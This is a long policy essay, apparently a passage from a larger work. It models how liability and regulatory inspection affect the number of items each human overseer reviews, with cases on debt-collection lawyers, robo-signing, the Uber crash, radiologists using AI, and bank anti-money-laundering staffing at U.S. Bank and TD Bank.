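Suppose overseers cost $60 an hour, τ is one minute, L is $1,000 and the machine gets 1% of items wrong. The best review time is then 138 seconds per item, which catches 90% of the errors. An overseer who works 2,000 hours a year can cover about 52,000 items at that pace, so a firm with 2 million items a year would hire 39 overseers.

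The formula for T* does not include the number of items, so if the firm doubles its volume, it still wants 138 seconds of review per item and hires 77 overseers. A rule requiring one overseer does not constrain the firm, and each extra item costs it $3.30 ($2.30 in review and $1 in payments for missed errors). Liability of this kind restrains volume much as a ratio rule does.

American negligence law uses similar reasoning. Under the Hand formula, a firm is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies this formula to AI.

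But the best time falls as the machine improves. The table keeps L at $1,000 and volume at 2 million items a year.

| Machine's error rate | Machine's errors a year | Best review time | Overseers the firm would hire | Errors missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100,000 | 235 seconds | 66 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 138 seconds | 39 | 2,000 |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 97 seconds | 27 | 2,000 |
| 0.2% | 4,000 | 42 seconds | 12 | 2,000 |
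| 0.1% | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |

The last column never changes because the firm stops reviewing once the share of items with an undetected error falls to cτ/L, which is 0.1% here. Until the machine's own error rate is that low, better software only reduces the firm's staff costs, and customers suffer as many errors as before. Once the machine reaches 0.1%, the firm would employ no overseers without the headcount rule. It keeps only the person the rule requires, and has no reason to give that person more time than it takes to sign.

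A defender of liability can reply that zero review is the right amount at an error rate of 0.1%, because a minute of review costs $1 and prevents only 63 cents' worth of harm. That is a good reply if L equals the full harm and the only aim is to prevent harm. It doesn't help anyone who wants the rule to protect jobs.

In practice, L is often much smaller than the harm. If each error missed on the machine with a 1% error rate does $1,000 of harm, but only one victim in five gets compensation, the firm's L is $200. Its best review time drops to 42 seconds, and its overseers miss half the errors instead of a tenth. If only one victim in ten gets compensation, the best review time is zero. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against its batch denials.

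The model treats all items alike, but a real firm would spend longer reviewing the risky ones. In the model, every missed error also adds the same amount to the firm's liability, which is not always true under the law.

### Lawyers who sign in bulk

Debt collection is a good test of the objection, because American courts have had to decide how much work a lawyer's signature implies. The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids collectors to imply falsely that a message comes from a lawyer. The leading case is *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. Philip Jackson was the part-time lawyer of a collection agency that sent computer-generated letters to about a million debtors a year. Most of the letters sent to Christ Clomon carried a printed copy of Jackson's signature. Jackson had approved the wording and the procedure but had never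 looked at Clomon's file. The court held that a lawyer's signature implies that the lawyer has formed an opinion about the debtor's case, so the letters were misleading.

Spending one minute on each debtor's file would have taken more than eight full-time lawyers. The agency paid Jackson about $24,000 a year, or 2.4 cents per debtor. Clomon sued Jackson personally and won $1,000, or a tenth of a cent for each of a year's debtors. That was the maximum for an individual with no financial loss to prove.

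Debtors can also sue as a class, but the Act then caps damages beyond actual losses at the lesser of $500,000 and 1% of the collector's net worth. For a million debtors, that is at most 50 cents each. Once a collector reaches the cap, sending more letters doesn't increase these damages, so L per error shrinks as volume grows and the model's first result fails here.

Later courts extended the doctrine, called "meaningful attorney involvement", from letters to lawsuits. The best-known example is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Frederick J. Hanna & Associates* (2015). The bureau, or CFPB, is the federal regulator of consumer finance. It alleged that the Hanna law firm had filed more than 350,000 collection suits in Georgia in five years with only 8 to 16 lawyers and hundreds of other staff. One lawyer signed about 138,000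 of them in two years. The firm allegedly expected its lawyers to spend no more than a minute on each suit, mainly checking grammar and spelling. (The court calculated that a lawyer who did nothing else full time would have had less than a minute per suit, but its figures work out at about 1.8 minutes.)

The Hanna firm objected that no standard defined how involved a lawyer had to be. The court agreed that no specific standard existed and said the required involvement depended on the facts of each case. But it let the case go ahead, because lawyers could be expected to know that skimming a complaint for typing errors is not meaningful involvement.

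The firm and its three partners settled without admitting the allegations. The court's final order, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Frederick J. Hanna & Associates* (2016), imposed a $3.1 million penalty, about $9 for each Georgia suit. If a lawyer's time cost $120 an hour, $9 would have paid for four and a half minutes of review. A firm certain of that penalty might have found it cheaper to review the suits, but one that put the risk at one in ten would have been willing to pay for only 27 seconds per suit.

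The order also requires the lawyer on each case to open the debtor's file in software that records the access, review specified documents and certify that the suit complies. This probably takes longer than a spelling check, but the order sets no minimum time and no maximum number of suits per lawyer.

At another firm, Pressler & Pressler in New Jersey, a lawyer named Ralph Gulko had the file on a debtor, Daniel Bock, open for four seconds before approving a suit for about $8,000. Gulko reviewed 673 complaints that day and rejected ten. If each took four seconds, the day's review took 45 minutes. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, the trial judge did not object to the automated checks that came before Gulko's review. He wrote that reasonable people could disagree about how much review was enough, but that "a four-second scan is not it". Bock's damages were $1,000. The CFPB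 later imposed a $1 million penalty on the firm, according to Smith Debnam's *CFPB Penalizes Yet Another Debt Collection Law Firm*.

Collectors have also won such cases. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co* (2018), the defendant, a law firm, had sent 4.2 million letters in about six years without a lawyer first reviewing each account. But its lawyers had written the templates, vetted the clients and set the criteria software used to remove unsuitable accounts. An advisory jury found that this made them meaningfully involved, and the judge agreed. In 2023 the Second Circuit ruled for another law firm. As Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Second Circuit Affirms Judgment in Favor of Law Firm* (2023) explains, that court has never set a minimum review time. Judges consider the time spent,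 what the lawyer looked at and whether the lawyer used legal judgment.

The Ohio decision is defensible, since a lawyer who designs a good filter may prevent more wrongful letters than one who glances at every file. (The firm did require a lawyer to review an account before suing.) But the decision also means that liability does not necessarily tie the number of lawyers to the number of letters, because designing a filter takes much the same work for four thousand letters as for four million.

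### Robo-signing

Mortgage companies did something similar with foreclosures. In many American states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home. It usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who claims to know the facts from the lender's records. Jeffrey Stephan, who ran a document team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month and did not check most of what they said. Working full time, he would have had about one minute for each. The press called the practice robo-signing.

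It came to light after Thomas Cox, a volunteer lawyer in Maine defending a homeowner against foreclosure, questioned Stephan under oath in June 2010. That September, GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states, and other large lenders soon halted foreclosures to review their own paperwork. In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers (the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures) reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states.

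The settlement addressed workload directly by requiring the servicers to have enough employees to prepare and verify court documents and to give them reasonable time to do it. It also banned volume-based pay that encouraged haste. "Enough" and "reasonable" leave room for argument, but the Hanna order contained nothing comparable.

This is the best evidence that liability can eventually limit volume per overseer, although the $25 billion settlement covered other abuses as well as careless signatures, such as mishandled requests for easier loan terms. Most of the money was relief for borrowers. Former homeowners who claimed a share of the cash received a little under $1,500 each. Many had stopped paying their mortgages, so they would have struggled to show that a careful affidavit would have saved their homes.

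### Why firms pay for only part of the harm

Small harms produce few lawsuits, and federal courts now reject some of those. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2016, a plaintiff has had to show a concrete injury even when a company has clearly broken a consumer law. Because of that decision, an appeals court set aside Bock's $1,000 judgment until the trial judge could decide whether he had suffered such an injury. In *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 2017), the judge found that he had and restored the judgment, more than five years after Bock sued.

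Appeals courts still disagree about what counts as a concrete injury. NCLC, a consumer law centre, describes a 2025 case in which a jury awarded a debtor $250 because a collector had taken 29 days to report that she disputed a debt. The appeals court overturned the award because she had no evidence that the delay had hurt her. Another appeals court that year let a man sue over a single unwanted letter. State courts do not always make it easier to sue. Orrick (2026), a law firm, reports the dismissal of a state case about markings on a debt collector's envelope, also for lack of a concrete injury.

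A regulator can bring cases that no individual would find worthwhile, as the CFPB did against the Hanna firm, but its priorities change. By July 2026 the CFPB had dropped 23 enforcement actions that were pending when President Trump took office, according to the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform (2026). It had also cancelled or changed at least 23 settlements.

Victims may not know they have a case. Cigna's patients learned about batch signing from journalists. In the Hanna case, most debtors settled or lost by default. When debtors responded, the firm often dropped the suit. The CFPB counted more than 40,000 dismissals in Georgia between 2009 and 2014 and believed that in many of them the firm could not support its claims. An error that a debtor contested usually cost the firm little more than the filing fee.

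Delayed payment reduces review time only moderately. If the firm in the model pays $1,000 five years after the error and discounts future costs at 8% a year, its L falls to $681 and its best review time falls from 138 seconds to 115. The effect is larger if the managers who set the pace expect to leave before the firm pays.

Insurance can weaken liability much more. If an insurer pays 80% of every claim and charges the same premium whatever the firm does, L falls to $200 and the best time to 42 seconds. (The Hanna order forbade the defendants to pass the penalty on to an insurer.) Htin is more optimistic about insurers, which see claims from many firms and can charge careless ones more. If the premium fell by more than the cost of extra review, the firm would pay for the review.

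Insurance premiums can limit volume only if they depend on the number of items reviewed or the time spent on each. American malpractice insurers have traditionally set a doctor's premium mainly by specialty and location, so a radiologist who reads twice as many scans may pay little or nothing extra, at least until patients file claims. An insurer could charge per scan or refuse to cover anyone who reads more than a certain number a day, but there seems to be no well-documented case of an insurer capping how many AI outputs one person may review.

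### When the overseer takes the blame

A firm also pays less if the blame falls on its overseer. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and its maker.

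The standard example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The safety driver's phone was streaming a television programme. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation.

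Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to rely on the automation. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the staff in each test car from two people to one. Htin argues that people cannot stay alert for long while watching a system that almost always works, so they cannot reliably meet a legal requirement for constant vigilance.

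The crash shows that a company and its overseer can face very different consequences, though it is weak evidence about volume because the driver had only one car to watch. If the overseer in the model bore half of L, the firm's share would fall to $500 and its best review time to 97 seconds. The overseer would then have a strong reason to slow down, but the firm usually sets the pace, as Debby Day found at Cigna.

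Overseers could in principle demand higher pay for taking the risk, which would shift the cost back to the firm. To do that, they would have to understand the risk and have other jobs to go to. Jackson, the debt collection lawyer, let his name be used on letters sent to a million people a year for $24,000.

### How jurors judge radiologists who use AI

Liability should work best in medicine, since a missed cancer does serious harm and the image remains as evidence. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which members of the public, acting as jurors, read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people judged one case and 682 the other.

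In the brain bleed case, 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI, and 50% did when AI had also missed the bleed. The share rose to 73% when AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* by AZmed, which sells such software. It fell to 49% when jurors also learned that half of the AI's alarms were false.

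An AI warning therefore increases a radiologist's liability for a miss, but it doesn't necessarily result in much more review. In the model, raising the chance of losing in court from 56% to 73% adds only 16 seconds of review. The added liability also gives radiologists a reason to accept every warning, which would protect them in court without extra time on the image but lead to unnecessary tests for healthy patients.

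A second experiment tested the amount of review more directly. In Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed despite an AI warning. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the warning. The share was 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

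Michael Bernstein, who worked on both studies, told AJMC (2026) that two readings take longer but reduce liability. Suppose the second reading costs $10 and a lost case costs $1 million. If the second reading lowers the chance of losing by 22 percentage points, it saves an average of $220,000 per lawsuit, so it pays for itself if at least one scan in 22,000 leads to a lawsuit of this kind. If such lawsuits are rarer, a practice that cared only about money would have each scan read once.

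The participants read short descriptions on their own, without expert witnesses or discussion with other jurors. AJMC (2026), reporting on the second study, adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would help when the AI also misses the abnormality. This matters for volume because a practice that wants to save time will be most tempted to hurry through the scans the AI has cleared.

Some patients have sued radiologists for reading too fast. *Dissonance Between Law Courts and the Science of Visual Perception* (2024) describes two such cases and argues that speed is not evidence of negligence, given how experts perceive images. The model gives this some support. A radiologist who finds errors twice as fast as the overseer in the first example, with a τ of 30 seconds, would spend 90 seconds on each image instead of 138 and miss 5% of errors instead of 10%. But a reviewer who spends four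 seconds where another spends two minutes would have to be far quicker at finding errors to justify the difference, and a court could ask for evidence of that. If courts ignored reading speed, a patient would have to prove that a careful radiologist would have seen the particular abnormality, and the number of scans read that day would be irrelevant.

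## How far inspection limits volume per overseer

An inspector can ask how many cases each employee handles before any harm occurs, whereas a patient or debtor who sues has to show what went wrong in one case. American anti-money-laundering rules are a good test of whether inspection works, because they start from a headcount rule and examiners return to large banks every year.

### From a named officer to a workload rule

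The Bank Secrecy Act is the main US law against money laundering. In 1992 Congress authorised minimum standards for banks' compliance programmes, including "the designation of a compliance officer" (FinCEN, 2026). The current regulation from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Act, requires each bank to designate "an individual or individuals" responsible for day-to-day compliance. Read literally, this is a headcount rule that requires at least one person per bank, whatever the bank's size.

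The officer doesn't look at each transaction. Software compares transactions with patterns, called scenarios, and raises an alert when one matches. Investigators on the officer's staff examine the alerts, and the bank must report suspicious activity to FinCEN. As a bank grows, it should get more alerts and need more investigators, unless it sets the software to raise fewer alerts.

Regulators read the requirement more broadly than its wording. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a penalty decision against U.S. Bank, appointing an officer is not sufficient if that person lacks the "authority, resources, or time" to do the job. On this reading, a bank can break the rule while keeping the same officer, because resources that were enough last year may not be enough if alerts double and the staff stays the same. Required staff therefore rises with volume, roughly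 as under a ratio rule. But the law names no ratio, so examiners, who for national banks come from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), have to judge how much is enough based only on the workload they know about.

### How U.S. Bank fitted its alerts to its staff

From at least 2009 until 2014, U.S. Bank set its software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. It also capped alerts from the six scenarios that produced the most. An employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts the bank worked was based "solely on staffing levels".

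The investigators may well have handled each alert carefully, so an examiner who pulled a finished file might have found nothing wrong. The problem was the suspicious activity that never reached the investigators. In 2012 the bank had 30 investigators and over $340 billion in assets, or more than $11 billion per investigator. Assets are a crude measure of workload. More directly, a check of wire transfers in June 2013 found that the software had flagged over 57,000 customers, some of them possibly duplicates, and that the bank had reviewed fewer than 100. Another setting stopped an account from triggering a second alert within 90 days, however suspicious its activity became. A limited review of three scenarios found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

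The bank had good evidence that its caps were too low. From 2007 its investigators had tested them by examining samples of activity just below the cut-off. In November 2011 the staff concluded that, over the past year, an average of half the sampled transactions had led to a report to FinCEN. Some employees wanted to raise more alerts, but in April 2012 the bank ended the tests.

In December 2009, U.S. Bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer in a memo that the staff was "stretched dangerously thin". The officer forecast 47% more alerts and 123% more inquiries from law enforcement, while staffing had stayed about the same. In a second memo in April 2010, the officer asked to discuss hiring. The chief compliance officer chose to fit the monitoring to the existing staff.

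The OCC warned the bank several times against doing this. In 2008 and 2010 it also found that nobody independent had checked the monitoring software. The bank responded by having the software's own manager write the evaluation and a colleague sign it with little checking. The manager assured the colleague that signing did not mean "validating anything", and noted that outside auditors would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

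Managers also hid the caps. The chief compliance officer removed mention of them from a presentation for the chief executive. When new managers took over the programme in 2012, their predecessors told them that regulators knew about the practice and had at least tacitly approved it. In 2013 the anti-money-laundering officer described the programme as an attempt to "pull the wool over the eyes" of the OCC.

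The caps appear to have come to light from inside the bank. A new chief risk officer raised concerns, and in 2014 the bank hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). The OCC learned the results and issued an order in October 2015. The bank then re-examined several six-month periods, found more than 24,000 alerts it had missed, and filed 2,121 late reports on over $700 million of suspicious activity.

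In February 2018 four federal authorities imposed penalties totaling $613 million. These also covered other failings, such as not monitoring money transfers by non-customers and not reporting a payday lender who laundered more than $2 billion through the bank. FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to act on warnings from staff and regulators.

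### Whether the saving was worth the risk

After 2015, U.S. Bank increased its compliance staff to 540, of whom 228 had duties that included investigating alerts. If it had needed all 228 from the start, it had been saving the cost of about 198 people. At an assumed $100,000 each, that is $19.8 million a year, or $99 million over five years, about a sixth of the penalty.

A bank deciding whether to hire doesn't know that it will have to pay, so it has to weigh a certain saving against a possible penalty. If it cares only about money, understaffing pays when

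S > qF / (1 + r)ᵗ

where S is the saving, q is the chance of a penalty, F is its size, t is the number of years between the saving and the penalty, and r is the yearly rate at which the bank discounts future costs. The table gives the chance of a penalty above which hiring would have been cheaper. It treats the whole saving as if it fell in the middle of the five years, about 6.5 years before the penalty.

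| Penalty attributed to understaffing | Without discounting | Discounted at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All of the $613 million | 16% | 27% |
| Half of it | 32% | 53% |

A bank that put the risk at one in five would therefore have hired the investigators only under the first set of assumptions. The estimated saving is probably too high, since the later staff served a larger bank under a regulator's order. The calculation also omits damage to the bank's reputation. But it shows why a penalty several times the saving may not deter a bank that expects to escape it.

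Regulators don't have to wait for a victim to sue, which avoids a major weakness of private liability. But they depend on evidence, much of which the bank controls. U.S. Bank lowered q by hiding its caps and by ending its tests, each of which had added to the proof that it was missing suspicious activity. If regulators punished only what a bank's own tests revealed, banks would have a reason not to test. Penalising U.S. Bank partly for stopping its tests was therefore a sensible response.

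Growth can also weaken deterrence. If a bank doubles its volume without hiring, it saves more each year on the investigators it should have added, so a fixed penalty would deter it less. FinCEN says it took U.S. Bank's size into account, but no formula ties the penalty to the missing staff.

### TD Bank repeats the mistake

The US business of TD Bank, a Canadian group, provides some evidence of how far the U.S. Bank penalty influenced other banks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024) describes how a senior compliance executive told an oversight committee about another bank's February 2018 settlement. The document doesn't name the other bank, but the details match U.S. Bank. The executive said that TD tested activity below its cut-offs, whereas the other bank had ignored or discontinued such tests. But TD had largely stopped testing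 by the beginning of 2018, and over the next five years it tested one of its roughly 40 scenarios.

TD expected its managers not to increase budgets, including the one for compliance, from year to year, a policy it called a "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, although profits had risen by about 26%. Between January 2018 and April 2024 the software left out 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or about $18.3 trillion. Many of these carried little risk, but three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts.

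Even the remaining alerts were too many for the staff, and in 2018 TD had a backlog of over 70,000, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). When a senior executive expressed concern the next year, the global head of the programme proposed, among other things, to "scale back review or investigative rigor". TD was thus ready to shorten reviews as well as exclude most transactions from them. Until about the summer of 2019, a single employee reviewed requests to close retail accounts that investigators considered too risky. Customers whose accounts were awaiting closure received more than $5 billion between 2018 and 2021.

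TD had an officer with relevant credentials throughout, and its programme looked adequate on paper. Unlike at U.S. Bank, regulators had known about many of the weaknesses for years. They fined TD $37.5 million in 2013, and the OCC told it to improve how it updated its monitoring. In 2015 the OCC told TD to watch high-risk customers more closely. TD told examiners in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that it was developing new scenarios for this, but it never used them. The inspectors' main failure was accepting promises of progress for too long.

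In October 2024 TD pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay about $3.09 billion. The OCC capped the assets of TD's US retail banks at $434 billion, as Banking Dive reported. If TD misses the deadlines for fixing its programme, the OCC may order it to cut those assets by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% for each further year of non-compliance (OCC, 2024). TD's board has to justify the resources it devotes to fixing the programme before it can pay a dividend.

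Inspection eventually made both banks hire. U.S. Bank increased its compliance staff by 156%, and TD nearly doubled its staff in the six months to May 2024, as the investigations advanced. Inspection may also have affected other banks. American Banker's *How staffing inadequacies are driving AML troubles* reports that, after TD's plea and similar cases, they quickly checked whether they had enough staff. This is stronger evidence of a limit on workload than most of the private lawsuits over hasty signatures provide.

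But the limit came late. U.S. Bank kept its caps for at least five years, and TD's largest penalty came eleven years after its first. During those years, volume per officer could rise almost as freely as if the law had only required banks to appoint an officer.

### Understaffed pharmacies in Ohio

Pharmacies face a similar headcount rule. American states generally require a pharmacy to have a pharmacist on duty while it dispenses medicines, and to name one pharmacist who is responsible for the pharmacy. Neither requirement by itself limits how many prescriptions a pharmacist checks in a day.

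Ohio's Board of Pharmacy has treated understaffing as a violation. In 2024 it fined a CVS store in Canton $250,000 and put it on probation after inspectors found too few staff and long delays in filling prescriptions. Later that year CVS settled cases involving more than 20 Ohio stores. The penalties totalled about $1.5 million, or roughly $70,000 a store. A full-time pharmacist earns well over $100,000 a year, so the fines alone would hardly persuade a chain to add one to each store. The threat to a store's licence is probably the stronger incentive, because a pharmacy that can't dispense loses its main business.

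Inspectors can also spot understaffing more easily in a pharmacy than in a bank, because patients complain when a prescription takes days, while nobody complains about an alert that a bank's software never raised. But a pharmacy can shorten its queue by checking prescriptions faster, which removes the delays that reveal understaffing and raises the risk of error.

### Supervision in 2025 and 2026

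US regulators have proposed raising the threshold for action against banks over their anti-money-laundering programmes. FinCEN and three bank regulators proposed new rules in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve followed with a matching proposal in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures and give less attention to isolated or technical ones. Comments on FinCEN's rule closed in June, and BDO still lists it as a proposal.

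FinCEN's proposal distinguishes between establishing a programme and maintaining it. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026) explains that once a bank has properly established a programme, FinCEN would generally act only on a significant or systemic failure to carry it out. A bank that starts with enough investigators and then grows without hiring more has presumably established its programme properly but failed to maintain it. The higher threshold would therefore delay action on gradual understaffing until it became serious. Under the proposed rule, an examiner who read U.S. Bank's 2009 memo might have found it harder to act before large numbers of reports went missing.

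Other parts of the proposal could have the opposite effect. Banks would still have to designate an officer based in the United States. Vedder's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Reform AML/CFT Compliance Framework* says an independent audit would also have to assess whether the bank had given its programme adequate resources. Done properly, such an audit could reveal a growing workload earlier than an examiner would. But the proposal also encourages banks to use machine learning and generative AI, and Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Proposes New Rule AML/CFT Programs* (2026) says it would give them significant protection for doing so. A bank could use such software to justify a smaller staff before anyone had tested the results.

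FinCEN concluded two anti-money-laundering enforcement actions in 2025, while other authorities concluded an estimated 35, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions*. Without comparable totals for earlier years, these figures don't show whether supervision has already loosened.

Regulators have continued to impose large penalties. In August 2026 FinCEN fined the broker UBS Financial Services $125 million, its second action against the firm. In October the OCC fined American Express's bank $350 million, citing inadequate resources and staff without enough expertise. *OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026) reports that the bank had failed to properly identify and report roughly $13 billion of suspected money laundering over the past decade. The penalty shows that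 regulators still consider staffing part of the duty, but it came after another long delay. The proposals would loosen supervision mainly in the early stages, when a staff shortage is cheapest to correct.

### What an inspector needs

To limit volume per overseer, an inspector first needs workload records that include the items nobody reviewed. U.S. Bank held its monthly count of alerts stable, so an inspector would have needed to compare the customers its software flagged with those its investigators examined. At TD, the inspector would also have needed a list of the transaction types that the software left out. The records should show staff numbers, backlogs and time per item over several years, so that a bank can't present a growing workload as normal.

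Inspectors also need test cases with known answers, like the planted errors that Spain's guide to Article 14 recommends. They could run invented transactions through a copy of the monitoring software to see which raise alerts. They could also slip old cases already proved suspicious into an investigator's ordinary queue, to test the investigator at the usual pace.

Inspectors can also sample the excluded items, which takes little extra work. In 2014 a consultant examined 68 U.S. Bank accounts that had fallen below the alert limits and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them, or 38%. If the sample was random, the true share was probably between 27% and 50%, which was enough to show that the limits were badly wrong. An examiner could have drawn a similar sample years earlier if the bank had disclosed the limits.

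Finally, the inspector needs the power to stop a firm's growth until staffing catches up with the workload. A fine comes long after the firm has saved money by understaffing, whereas a growth limit costs the firm money for as long as the problem lasts and keeps the workload from growing further. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, said in 2023 that the agency would "actively consider" such limits when banks failed to fix known problems on time, according to American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay*.

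TD's limit is an imperfect example because it applies to assets. A bank can process more payments, and so create more work for its investigators, without holding more assets. It can also prosper under an asset cap. In August 2026 TD reported rapidly growing US profits and repeated its plan to open 100 new US branches (Place, 2026, *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches*). The 2024 order does require the OCC's consent for new branches, so examiners can ask about staffing first. Limiting new accounts or payments until the backlog cleared would address the workload more directly.

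## What happens to the number of mandated jobs

Inspection eventually led U.S. Bank to employ 540 compliance staff, but the rule on compliance officers guaranteed only one of those jobs. The employment floor is the smallest number of jobs that a rule guarantees across an industry. If the rule requires k overseers for each counted unit, and the industry has U units, the floor is

E = kU

Output affects the floor only by changing the number of units. If the industry's total output is Q, the average unit produces Q/U, and volume per overseer is

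Q/E = (Q/U)/k

The law fixes k, the number of overseers required per unit, so the ratio of mandated jobs to output depends only on the average size of a unit. Mandated jobs grow as fast as output if the growth comes from additional units, and more slowly if existing units get bigger.

In an industry of 1,000 firms, a rule that requires two overseers at each firm sets a minimum of 2,000 jobs. If output grows tenfold while mergers leave 200 firms, the minimum drops to 400 jobs and each overseer covers 50 times as much output as before. Growth accounts for a factor of ten and the mergers for a factor of five.

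The number of American commercial banks fell by 27% between 2015 and 2024, so a rule that requires one compliance officer per bank guaranteed 27% fewer jobs. Compliance employment didn't necessarily fall, since large banks employ hundreds of people beyond the one the rule requires. The rule determines actual employment only when banks would otherwise employ fewer people than it requires, for instance because software has taken over most of the checking.

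The formula gives the number of posts, which can differ from the number of jobs. If the law lets one person serve as the named officer of five small firms, those five posts amount to one job. A unit that operates around the clock needs several people to fill a single post.

### Fewer jobs, fewer jobs per unit of output, and a smaller share of income

A prediction that oversight rules will fail to protect workers can mean that there will be fewer overseers, that there will be fewer overseers per unit of output, or that overseers will receive a smaller share of the industry's income. The table continues the example, assuming that the industry starts with $10 billion in revenue, that the price of its product halves as output grows tenfold, and that firms employ only the overseers the rule requires.

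| | At the start | Ten times the output, no mergers | Ten times the output, 200 firms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required overseers | 2,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Volume per overseer (start = 1) | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Industry revenue | $10 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Overseers' share of revenue at $100,000 each | 2% | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| Salary that would keep the share at 2% | $100,000 | $500,000 | $2.5 million |

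None of the three predictions follows from the rule alone. The prediction that mandated jobs will fall relative to output needs the weakest assumption, which is that output grows faster than the number of units, as happens whenever established firms expand and few new ones appear.

The number of jobs can fall in two ways. Mergers, longer trains and other changes that reduce the number of units lower the floor itself. Or firms that used to employ more overseers than the rule required can cut back to the floor, with no change in the number of units. If neither happens, the number of jobs stays the same however much output grows. (On the largest US railways, train jobs fell both in number and relative to traffic between 2018 and 2022, but about half of the lost jobs were due to falling traffic.)

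The prediction about income also depends on overseers' salaries rising more slowly than revenue per overseer. In the example, salaries would have to rise fivefold without mergers, or 25-fold with them, to keep overseers' share of revenue from falling.

### Doctorow's radiologists

Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and activist, described a sharp fall in mandated jobs in a December 2025 lecture, published on Pluralistic as *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*. In his example, an AI salesman advises a hospital to dismiss nine-tenths of its radiologists, which saves $20 million a year, and to pay half of that to the AI company. The remaining radiologists check the software's diagnoses at "superhuman speed". They take the blame if the software misses a tumour, because "It's their signature on the diagnosis." Doctorow calls a person in this position an "accountability sink", a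 term he borrows from the writer Dan Davies.

Doctorow repeated the example in June 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *How to Think About AI*. In this version, the hospital has ten radiologists who cost $3 million a year and read 100 X-rays a day each. After the dismissals, the last one clicks OK "a hundred times a minute". These figures are not quite consistent. In an eight-hour day, ten radiologists who read 100 X-rays each have almost five minutes per image, and one radiologist who reads all 1,000 has 29 seconds. For that radiologist to click OK a hundred times a minute, the hospital would also have to take 48 times as many X-rays.

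The rule alone would allow even deeper cuts than Doctorow imagines. Suppose a law requires a radiologist's signature on every scan, and each of the 32,000 radiologists Doctorow counts in the United States reads 100 scans a day, 250 days a year. Together they read 800 million scans a year. If signing a scan without reading it takes three seconds, about 330 people working full time could sign them all. Doctorow's cut to one-tenth of the workforce would leave 3,200 radiologists, roughly ten times as many as the rule requires.

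So far, nothing like this has happened. Mousa wrote in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that demand for human radiologists was at an all-time high, eight years after the release of CheXNet, an AI model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. About half of US radiologists now use AI in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*. US radiologists typically earn around half a million dollars a year, well above the $300,000 implied by Doctorow's example.

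In *The John Henry Generation*, the radiologist Josh Ewell describes a worsening shortage of radiologists and expects AI to relieve it at first. A shortage usually means more scans for each radiologist, so volume per overseer may well be rising while employment is strong. That would fit the prediction about jobs relative to output but contradict the prediction about the number of jobs.

Doctorow told Democracy Now! that he was not predicting radiologists would end up this way, because they are in short supply and have a lot of market power. His claim is about what AI companies want to sell, so it is hard to refute with today's employment data, but the example is also a weak guide to what hospitals will do. AI has improved a great deal since 2025, so Mousa's evidence of strong demand then is of little use for predicting the next few years.

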